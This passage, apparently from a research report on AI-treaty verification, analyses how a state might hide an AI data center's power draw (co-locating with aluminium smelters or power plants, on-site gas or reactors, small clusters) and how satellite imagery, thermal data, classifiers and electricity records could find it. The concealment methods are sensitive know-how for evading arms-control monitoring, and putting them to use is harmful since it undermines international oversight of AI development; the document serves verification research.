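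Harack and colleagues describe a cooperative alternative. The inspected state would supply a description of its grid, the verifier would supply its own estimates, and a computer that both sides trust would test whether the two agree without revealing either. They think coarse data could be enough to expose undeclared data centers. They also recognize that a state might refuse, because detailed knowledge of a power grid is valuable to an enemy and the verifier could design its questions to extract more than the treaty requires. The inspected state could also learn from the questions how much the other side's intelligence services know. Both objections seem serious, and securing the computer would not remove them, because the parties must still learn something from its answers.

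### Sharing a connection with another large user

Placing the data center inside or beside another large user or producer of power, known as co-location, can remove the need for a conspicuous new connection. Aluminium smelters are a close match because they also draw a heavy, steady load. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 13.5 MWh, so a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year uses 770 MW on average. A 130 MW data center would add 17 percent to that load.

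A verifier could expose this by comparing the smelter's metal output with its electricity use. With the data center included, the smelter would seem to need 15.8 MWh per tonne, which is very inefficient for a modern plant. The operator could claim to have made 84,000 tonnes more metal than it did, but then its alumina purchases and aluminium shipments would be too low for the claimed output. Industry-wide figures would not reveal the data center. China produced 45 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Making that much takes about 608 TWh, and the data center would add only 0.2 percent.

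The smelter also provides some thermal cover, since roughly half of its electricity, nearly 400 MW in this example, becomes waste heat. Much of that heat leaves through roof vents in the long halls where the metal is made. But smelters do not normally need rows of chillers, so the data center's cooling equipment would look out of place unless the operator hid it or found another use for it.

Steelworks are less consistent as cover for a data center. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap, uses about 0.45 MWh per tonne, so a mill making a million tonnes a year averages only about 50 MW. The furnace's large swings in power use could mask the fluctuations from AI training, but when it stopped for repairs, the data center's load would remain. Large works that make iron in blast furnaces use more electricity and often generate some of it from their own waste gas, which a grid meter does not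 record. A works in decline may also have spare power lines and transformers. China's crude steel output fell by 4.4 percent in 2025, and its larger industrial companies ran at 74.4 percent of capacity, so a verifier could look for plants whose output has fallen while their electricity use has not.

A data center inside a power station can take its electricity before it reaches any grid meter. Suppose a coal plant generates 600 MW and diverts 130 MW. It delivers only 470 MW to the grid, so it appears to burn 28 percent more coal per unit of electricity than it should. Old equipment or poor operation might explain part of the difference. The verifier would compare the electricity the plant sells with its coal deliveries, the size of its coal pile and its emissions. At a hydroelectric plant, the verifier would compare electricity sales with the river's flow, and at a nuclear plant, with the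 heat the reactor produces, which is difficult to establish without inspectors or good records.

Military bases are harder to check because they make no product that a verifier could compare with their electricity use, and they have ordinary reasons to keep visitors out. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. A treaty could make that advice binding. But few bases need as much power as 120,000 homes, and the supply lines cross land outside the fence.

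### Generating power on site

Dedicated generation, meaning a power plant that supplies one site without using the public grid, removes the site from the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring "at any scale". They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make off-grid plants normal. Such plants are already normal to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the Stargate site in Texas will probably rely more on the grid over time, after starting with its own gas plant. A power plant would therefore be a sign of cheating beside a building with no obvious need for 130 MW, but not beside a declared data center.

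The table shows the traces that the plant itself leaves at a constant 130 MW. The calculations assume ordinary-quality fuel, and every quantity would be 7.7 times larger at 1 GW.

| Source | Fuel or water | Carbon dioxide per year | Plant and heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 40% efficient | 285 million m³ a year | 0.57 million tonnes | Pipeline or storage tanks, turbines, exhaust stacks; 195 MW of extra heat |
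| Coal, 38% efficient | 510,000 tonnes a year | 1.0 million tonnes | Railway or dock, coal and ash piles, chimney; 210 MW of extra heat |
| Hydropower, 100-metre drop | 147 m³ a second | Almost none in operation | Dam or intake, pipes, turbine hall; little extra heat |
| Small reactor, 33% efficient | About 3 tonnes of uranium fuel a year | Almost none in operation | Reactor building, security, cooling; 264 MW of extra heat |

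Gas is the easiest of these to supply without visible traffic, because a buried pipeline can deliver it. The purchase would not stand out in national fuel statistics, since 285 million cubic metres is only about 0.1 percent of China's yearly gas production. The turbines are easier to find than the gas. Epoch AI used turbine permits, among other evidence, to map American data centers, according to the technology news site TechSpot. A state hiding a site would not publish a permit, and some plants run without one, as xAI's methane turbines in Memphis allegedly did, according to the AI Incident Database entry that lists The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026). Thermal images could still show turbines that have no public permit, because a turbine's exhaust stack can be much hotter than anything on the data center itself.

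A coal plant needs about two 5,000-tonne trainloads a week and somewhere to put the ash. A hydroelectric plant needs no fuel deliveries, but new dams are very hard to hide, so a more likely choice is an existing dam that quietly stops sending part of its output to the grid. Hydroelectric output also varies by season, whereas a training cluster needs power all year.

A reactor can run for a year or more without refuelling, and some naval reactors run for decades. Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though it would not be trivial. This is probably harder than the comparison suggests. Most naval reactors use much of their steam to drive propellers, so a data center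 would need additional turbines and generators to turn that steam into electricity. The reactor would also need a way to shed about two watts of heat for every watt of electricity it supplied. Rival navies watch nuclear shipyards and ports closely, and they might notice a vessel that never sailed or a reactor that left the yard without being installed in a vessel.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and satellite images as independent sources of evidence, so a site that escapes one may still show up in the other. The two are connected, however, when a builder can choose the power supply. Leaving the grid makes the electricity records less useful but adds a power plant that a satellite may see. Sharing a host's connection leaves less to see from above but creates a discrepancy in the host's accounts. Few options avoid both problems at 130 MW, and even fewer do at 1 GW.

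Small sites are much less constrained. A 6 MW cluster could run on the spare capacity of an ordinary factory, or on diesel generators that burn about 36,000 litres a day, roughly one road tanker's load. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster in a set of 5,000-chip clusters. Twenty such clusters would have as many chips as the single large site, which has 100,000. They estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, the work that now takes 130 MW would need about 32 MW.

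## What satellites have recorded at known AI data centers

Commercial archives hold years of satellite photographs of AI data centers, including many of their power plants, transformers and chillers. Two organisations have published much of the detailed work on these images. The Federation of American Scientists followed one site through construction and identified the equipment at another. Epoch AI catalogues nearly a hundred sites and estimates the power of each. Their findings are not fully independent, because the analyst who wrote the Federation's study had also annotated images for Epoch's catalogue.

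Analysts rely mainly on daylight photographs. The free ones come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that together pass over most land about every five days and take images with pixels 10 metres wide. At that resolution, a hall of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels, and a 2,000-square-metre building that could hold 10,000 chips covers about 20. An analyst can see that either has appeared, but a cooling fan 5 metres across is smaller than one pixel. Identifying most of a data center's equipment requires images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer, which cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Analysts therefore tend to use the free images to date the construction and the expensive ones to identify the equipment.

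### From cleared land to a finished hall

The Federation lists eight stages of construction: clearing the land, laying out the data hall, pouring the foundations, putting up the steel frame, adding the roof, adding the walls, building the substation and cooling plant, and commissioning.

Its example is a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna Data Centers, announced it would build 20 data halls of 5 MW each there, covering 100,000 square metres. The Federation's analyst compared the company's statements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

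| Stage | What the images of Ajman showed | Date of the images | Does it identify a data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and layout | Two fenced yards with vehicles and storage units, then a site boundary and a new road | May to November 2024 | No |
| Foundations | A dark layer, which pale slabs gradually covered | Unfinished on 3 April 2025, with part still exposed on 22 August | Rarely, if the layout of the computer racks is visible |
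| Steel frame | Thin metal structures, apparently nearing completion | 22 August 2025 | No |
| Roof | A roof well under way | 13 November 2025 | Weakly |
| Substation, cooling and generators | The series of images ends before this stage | After November 2025 | Yes, when they appear together |

The early stages of construction are visible for a long time. At least part of the foundations were exposed for 141 days, during which Sentinel-2 would have passed over about 28 times. Even if clouds had obscured the site on 60 percent of those passes, a verifier would have had about 11 usable images. A builder could shorten this period by working faster or putting up a temporary cover, but a cover that large would itself be conspicuous. The gaps between high-resolution images can be longer. The Federation's series has none between 16 November 2024 and 3 April 2025, because the analyst used what was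 available for free. A state that suspected the site could have ordered new images.

Evidence that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse comes much later. Eighteen months after the first image of the Ajman yards, the site was still a large building with an unfinished roof. Data centers typically have big, flat, pale roofs, but so do warehouses. The Federation suggests looking at the edges of the building, since trucks and loading bays with no other equipment probably mean a warehouse. Open foundations can sometimes show where the rows of racks will go, but the roof soon hides them.

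Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies an AI data center by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Factories often have a substation, and cold stores have cooling equipment. The backup generators, which stand beside the hall in long rows of identical boxes without fans, may be the most useful feature for ruling out a factory, because few factories keep enough generators to replace their whole supply. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load. A covert site might also do without most of its generators and accept that a power cut would stop training. The analyst would then have to rely on the cooling equipment and the substation.

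Substations are easy to recognise in the United States, where the transformers and metal frames usually stand on an open grey lot. In China a plain rectangular building often covers them, though the cables coming out of it remain visible. Builders in the Emirates may put the equipment indoors because of the heat, and the local utility's power station beside the Ajman site is under a white roof. An analyst trained on American images could therefore overlook a foreign substation that nobody had tried to disguise.

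The Ajman images are most persuasive as a check on the builder's claims. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new boundary. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the builder was still adding slabs in late May. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the main frame was almost certainly not finished. The images also made the original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 look impossible. By April, Khazna was promising to complete an initial phase in December 2026, which is more consistent with the 18 to 30 months that most data centers take from concept to commissioning.

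Satellite images showed the construction yards more than five months before Khazna announced the project, but at that stage the yards could have been for almost any kind of building. The analyst knew which yards to examine because the company later said what it was building. A verifier looking at a covert site would have the same kind of images but no announcement to explain them.

### The equipment outside Colossus

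A builder that takes over an existing building may skip the early stages. In 2024 xAI put its Colossus data center in a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A search for newly cleared land and new halls could have missed Colossus, one of the world's largest AI training clusters, which had 200,000 chips by the time of the Federation's study. The equipment outside the factory was much easier to see.

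A satellite image from October 2025 shows three substations, two kinds of cooling equipment, gas turbines and backup generators. The turbines have round exhaust stacks and large air filters, and stand in rows facing the same way. The Federation's analyst used the substations to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had published an annotated image that listed one substation at 8 MW and a planned second one at 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility later said it expected to deliver another 150 MW, which is close to that estimate.

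The estimate is a weaker test of satellite imagery than it first appears, because the utility had already supplied the figure for a similar substation next door. At a covert site, an analyst would have to compare the equipment with substations elsewhere and might not know the equipment's voltage. Those comparisons could still distinguish a large industrial power supply from that of a shop or office, which may be enough to justify a closer look.

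The gas turbines are a better example of imagery revealing something an operator had not disclosed. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. The October satellite image shows 12 turbines.

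An environmental group arranged the flight over the site whose photographs revealed the 35 turbines. The Federation says satellite images could have served the same purpose, and its count of 12 turbines from orbit supports this. But the photographs exposed a violation because local activists knew where to look and could compare the number of turbines with a permit. A state hiding a site from its treaty partners would not give them a permit showing how many turbines to expect.

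Power equipment can also be some distance from the computers. For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to an Epoch AI note in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An analyst who found no generation beside a suspect building would therefore need to follow its power lines. In the same note, Epoch AI estimated that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2, based on the appearance of the turbines and a nearby battery facility, as well as earlier posts by Elon Musk. The images helped show that the power supply was ready, but an analyst couldn't have determined the number or type of chips from them alone.

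### Which machines are running

A daylight photograph can show that a turbine is present without showing whether it is on. The Federation considers such images better for tracking construction than operation, because a completed site looks much the same from one image to the next. Cars in the parking lot show that people are probably working there, but not what they are doing. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones to tell when a known site is operating, but a covert site's host would probably not allow them.

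In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution (SatVu, 2025). The company claims that the image distinguishes rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms runs one in Rockdale that uses 700 MW, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

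The claim is plausible because working coolers and transformers have warm surfaces and the image is sharp enough to distinguish them. But SatVu chose the image to promote its service, and the release includes no temperatures or comparison with the mine's own records, so "active" and "dormant" are the company's interpretation. If the site is Riot's, it also uses several times as much power as the 100 MW data center in the earlier calculations, and its owner wasn't trying to hide it.

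The image was at least two years old when SatVu released it, although the company describes it as showing "near-real-time activity". Payload reports that it came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite launched in June 2023 and worked until December of that year, so the image must date from those months.

SatVu (2026) announced the launch of the replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that commercial operations had begun by 29 June. The World Meteorological Organization's satellite register, *Satellite*, lists it as operational and crossing the equator northbound at noon local time, so it crosses southbound at about midnight. The midnight pass is better for detecting waste heat, though paving can still be warm then.

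SatVu's new sample images show an oil refinery in Cuba, the roads of Riyadh giving off stored heat at night, and a fuel and chemicals plant in South Africa. According to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, the company says it saw activity at the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced it, but refineries contain much hotter equipment than AI data centers do. None of the images shows a data center, so the Rockdale mine remains SatVu's main published example of a large computing site.

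Reports about a third satellite, HotSat-3, conflict. The National's *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026) says that HotSat-3 launched in April and that SatVu began publishing its images two months later. Those dates are so close to HotSat-2's that the newspaper probably used the wrong name. Earlier that year, Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reported that the company planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 as a step towards ten satellites, which together could revisit a place up to 20 times a day. That rate is planned for the full group, so a verifier shouldn't expect it from the one satellite whose launch is well documented.

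The National also reports a claim by SatVu's chief technical officer that the images are detailed "enough to see inside pipes and buildings". This is not literally true, because the camera measures only the temperature of outside surfaces.

### From a news report to an estimate in megawatts

Epoch AI usually learns that a data center exists before it looks for the building. Its leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media, commercial databases and its own earlier research. For example, it learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and it had already recorded OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in a database of computing clusters.

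When Epoch knows only the city or county, its researchers search Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images by hand. After learning that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large area of cleared land there, zoomed in, and saw that the buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. If a search like this fails, they look for an address in written sources, often using AI tools.

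The Mississippi case shows that people can find a large data center in satellite images when they have a rough location and a similar building for comparison. A news report had narrowed the search to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, less than 1/4,000 of the roughly 8.1 million in the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. Stanford HAI estimates that one analyst can search 100 square kilometres a day. At that rate, the county would take about 19 days and the country more than 200 years. Knowing what the building would look like also made the search much easier, but a covert site need not have a familiar design.

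Epoch AI has also found sites without a specific tip. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, it came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This is better evidence that an analyst can recognise an unfamiliar data center from above, but finding one is much more likely in a business park that already contains another than in a randomly chosen industrial area.

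Once Epoch has an exact location, it looks for permits. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may state the number and size of the planned generators. Some applications include blueprints or name the owner. The total generator capacity is often a good guide to the site's peak power, except where the owner has chosen less backup. Plans can change, so Epoch checks recent images to see what the builder has installed.

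Its estimate of power from an image begins with the cooling equipment. Researchers identify the type, count the units and measure features such as the number and width of the fans. They then apply a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. If the resulting cooling capacity is C, the calculation is:

IT power = C ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

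The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the coolers must also remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of this calculation. The images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, from which Epoch's model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW at the standard conversion of 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton (4,396 watts).

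The close match shows that the model can estimate cooling capacity accurately, but a building may not use all of that capacity. Epoch estimates that each building at the Omaha site has about 79 MW of IT power, far less than 210 MW. Spare cooling towers or unfilled space might explain some of the difference. Even where owners fill the space, Epoch estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of a data center's capacity.

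Epoch acknowledges that an individual cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double its estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice the errors have been smaller. Two estimates nearly matched known cooling capacities, and others fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. The model would probably be somewhat less accurate at new sites, because Epoch adjusted it using some of the same reference data. In a broader analysis, Epoch found that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

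Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Abilene site, Epoch had six sources, including reports of the power supply and estimates from the cooling equipment and chips. These gave a range of 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. At Colossus, the cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 MW, where the expected capacity was 300 MW.

An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. Researchers caught the mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error at an unfamiliar site might have gone unnoticed.

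Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty. In 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is hard to determine the number and type of chips from satellite imagery. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the data center's opening date and from records of which companies own which chips. It then divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, to estimate the number of chips.

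The amount of computing a site can do with a given amount of power depends substantially on its chips. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power, and each chip's own power has to be multiplied by 1.74 to include the other equipment. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with that equipment, so the site could hold 82,000 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,200 watts in its GB200 servers and does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. The site could hold only 48,000 B200s, but they would equal about 121,000 H100s. The cooling equipment outside would be the same in both cases. At a covert site, the verifier would probably not know the owner or the opening date, which could help identify the chips, and would have to report a range of computing capacity.

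The most important limitation for detecting hidden sites is that cooling equipment, the feature analysts find most useful, isn't always visible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch says one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Thirty thousand Trainium2 chips would equal roughly 20,000 H100s, twice the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider an unconcealed site mostly detectable. Epoch expects such buildings to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat in the same space. Someone who has seen one of these buildings before can still recognize its distinctive shape, as happened in Mississippi, and a verifier can also look for generators and substations.

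### How complete the catalogue is

Epoch AI's catalogue originally covered "an estimated 15% of AI compute" that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch's November 2025 description, quoted by 404 Media. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite this figure, but some press accounts have wrongly reported it as the share the catalogue missed. Epoch's methodology page now puts coverage at 46 percent as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

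The current catalogue covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of about 157 MW each, according to Epoch AI. The largest, with 1,037 MW of IT power, is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. The smallest are below 50 MW. The owners include the world's largest technology companies. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and local news are unusually easy to find.

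Some of the missing 54 percent may be in data centers that satellites can see but Epoch hasn't studied, because it gives priority to the largest sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AI computing that satellites failed to detect. The rise from 15 to 46 percent in about a year reflects both Epoch's additional research and the construction of new large sites, so it doesn't measure how quickly a verifier would find a concealed site. Epoch does expect to miss some sites, especially those below 100 MW, because no news report or database mentions them.

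Following a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) presents software that, given a site's coordinates, downloads free Sentinel-2 images of it from different dates, and uses it to compare an Amazon site in November 2024 and November 2025.

None of the owners in these studies was known to be hiding a data center from another country. Companies may keep a site's user or chips secret, but they generally leave generators outside and apply for permits. The successful identifications are therefore weak evidence of how often analysts would find a site that a state had designed to look like something else. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even ordinary large data centers in satellite photographs without knowing the location, because many of the buildings are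 too generic. A fairer test would give searchers images of a large area without news reports, permits or addresses, and count both the data centers they missed and the warehouses they flagged by mistake.

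## Tests of automated search for data centers in satellite images

Software could examine every building in a country, which would take a team of analysts too long. But most published work only describes data centers at known addresses and does not search for unknown ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) starts from a vendor's list of addresses and uses maps and images to check the building at each one. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) takes its sites from a collection of texts and from company records. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) applies a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to hexagonal regions of about 1,800 square kilometres that contain data centers already on record. An undeclared building would be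 missing from all three datasets.

Buskirk's 2016 master's thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, was an early attempt to recognise data centers from images alone. Buskirk described each place by how brightness changes in rings around a central point, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. The images were 79 Landsat 8 scenes, whose ordinary pixels are 30 metres wide. A 2,000-square-metre building covers about two pixels, so the method could have worked only for much larger sites.

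### Clymer's classifier

The best-known public test is of *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest was labelled as a university cluster. They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that.

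The four misses were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, and the largest of them was 3.2 MW. The test therefore included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that the program always fails on small ones. A classifier that found half of all such sites would still miss all four about once in sixteen tries.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the test. If there were 20, a program that misses 14 percent of large data centers would have about a one in twenty chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a program that misses 3 percent would have about the same chance.

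They don't give a false positive rate either, the share of other buildings that the program wrongly flags. This is the more serious omission, because a program that flagged every building would also find every data center. Classifiers generally produce a score, and lowering the cut-off can find more real sites but also produce more false alarms. A detection threshold of 10 MW therefore means little without a false positive rate.

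### Why the limit might fall near 10 MW

The search should get harder at about this size because the cooling equipment changes. Koopmanschap and Barten write that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, they expect tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, which look different from the small units on some commercial roofs.

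Below that size, a data center's cooling equipment resembles that of ordinary buildings. One or two air-cooled chillers can remove the 1 MW of heat from 1,000 H100-equivalents. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19 percent of the floor space, so many large buildings have similar equipment. A container with 100 H100-equivalents needs two to six indoor cooling units, each connected to an outdoor condenser. These condensers resemble the packaged air conditioning found at 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

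The argument supports the claim that small sites are hard to find better than the claim that large ones are easy to find. If cooling towers are uneconomic below 5 MW, a small site probably won't have them, but a large site can also do without them. The Stargate site in Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. A 10 MW air-cooled site would need about ten times as many chillers as a 1 MW site, so the classifier would have to recognise an unusual number of ordinary machines, which is a less distinctive clue than a row of towers.

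More than 150,000 American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. That is only 3 percent of buildings below that size, but they make up almost all of the country's nearly 6 million commercial buildings. Most of those with towers probably have one or two small rooftop units rather than an array, and the software needs sharp images to tell the difference.

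Koopmanschap and Barten rate four methods of finding a site whose owner has not tried to hide it. They rate the same methods much lower against deliberate concealment.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Does not work | Does not work |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Does not work |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Does not work |
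| Documents and human sources | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works |

These are the two researchers' judgements, and the satellite row relies heavily on Clymer's test. They expect only documents and people to be of any use as sources at 100 H100-equivalents. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort.

### False alarms and rare targets

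Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a country has a million industrial buildings, five of which are covert data centers, and the classifier flags all five. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, the verifier has about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 200 is real.

The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The last column assumes that an analyst must review 1 square kilometre of imagery per alarm and can review 100 square kilometres a day, the rate Stanford HAI estimated.

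| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Analyst time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.01% | 500 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.05% | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5% | 1 day |

A thousand false alarms would be too many sites for inspectors to visit, but one analyst could review the images in two working weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which might be considered good in a research paper, the same review would take one analyst about two years. The analyst could dismiss a warehouse with a row of loading bays fairly quickly, but a cold store with a large cooling plant might stay on the list.

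The software would also flag legitimate data centers. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. Bordelon, a librarian at Princeton, describes a commercial database that covers more than 13,000 data centers worldwide. A verifier could remove declared sites from the list of flagged sites, and could remove more if a treaty required states to declare ordinary data centers too.

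Later searches should be easier, because the verifier can record which buildings it has cleared and concentrate on new or altered ones. But a factory can become a data center, as the Electrolux plant in Memphis did, so the verifier would also have to check cleared buildings for new cooling and power equipment.

### Adding a second signal

A second kind of evidence can shorten the list greatly. Suppose the verifier obtains electricity records and checks them for a large, steady load, a test that flags 90 percent of real sites and 2 percent of ordinary buildings. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the 1,000 false alarms fall to 20. The second test will sometimes discard a real site, but on average 4.5 of the five remain, so nearly one alarm in five is now real.

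Assuming that the two tests are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten also do, underestimates how many false alarms will pass the electricity test. The buildings that an image classifier is most likely to mistake for data centers have a lot of cooling equipment, such as cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and these also tend to draw power around the clock. If 30 percent of the false alarms pass the electricity test instead of 2 percent, 300 remain, and only one in 68 of the remaining alarms is real. The best second signal is one that these buildings would not produce, such as a record of AI chip deliveries.

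Surface warmth in coarse satellite data seems to be a poor signal for automated search. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes research that compared 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites, using 13 years of thermal images. When the data centers opened, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because their roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. Waste heat caused minimal warming at night. Software that searched daytime images for warming would have rejected these sites.

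Air pollution may be more useful where a site burns gas for its own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour, detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. A cold store on the public grid would produce no plume. But Colossus 2 needs nearly 1 GW for computing, and the researchers already knew where its power plant was. Similar turbines supplying 130 MW would emit roughly an eighth as much, and each TEMPO pixel covers 9 square kilometres, which could include other sources such as roads and factories. A verifier who traced the plume would also find the power plant rather than the computers, which at Colossus 2 are about 1.5 kilometres away.

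### Newer models

The verifier needs images of buildings before software can classify them. Sharp images of a country the size of France would cost at least $8 million at the lowest commercial price of about $15 per square kilometre, and the verifier would have to buy new ones to notice changes. The verifier could reduce the cost by searching coarse images first and buying sharp ones only for places that look like possible data center sites.

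New tools make that first search easier. Google DeepMind (2025) released AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that combines many kinds of satellite data into one summary of each place. According to Geo Week News (2026), the summary is a list of 64 numbers for every 10-metre square on Earth, based on a year of observations that include thermal and radar data. A user can select one place and search for others with similar numbers. Earth Genome's *Visualizing a Planet of Embeddings* introduces Earth Index, a search tool of this kind, and the organisation has also tried adding a second classifier to AlphaEarth's summaries.

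A verifier could start such a search from a few hundred known data centers. But the 10-metre squares are too coarse to show individual chillers, so the results would probably include many warehouses with similar roofs and surroundings. Earth Genome also promotes Earth Index for monitoring fish farms in Chile, which should be much easier to tell from open water than a data center is from the buildings around it on an industrial estate.

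For the second stage, software has to find small equipment in a large image. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested a method on 800 images of industrial facilities in the United States, India and China. Each image covers about 4 square kilometres at roughly half a metre per pixel. Shrinking a whole image to fit a typical model reduces a coal plant's chimney to 14 pixels. Their program instead zooms in, choosing one quarter of the image at each step, and asks a general AI model yes-or-no questions about the parts expected there. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, it beat the best earlier methods that need no training on labelled images by more than 10 percentage points.

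A verifier could adapt the program to different countries by changing its descriptions of data center parts, for example by telling it to expect a roofed substation in China and an open one in Texas. The verifier could also update the descriptions when the technology changes, without retraining the model, which is useful because cooling designs for AI data centers are changing quickly.

Mondal and colleagues also asked an AI model to state its confidence in 35,200 answers. The stated confidence was at least 90 percent for nearly all of them, and on average it was about as high when the model reported a part missing as when it reported one present. Stated confidence would therefore be almost useless to a verifier deciding which alarms to examine first. They got better results by using the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

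The test falls well short of a search for covert sites. The program assigns each image to whichever of six kinds of facility scores highest, so it cannot label an image as containing none of them. A verifier's software would have to do that for nearly every building it examined.

### A Chinese site, and what agencies may have

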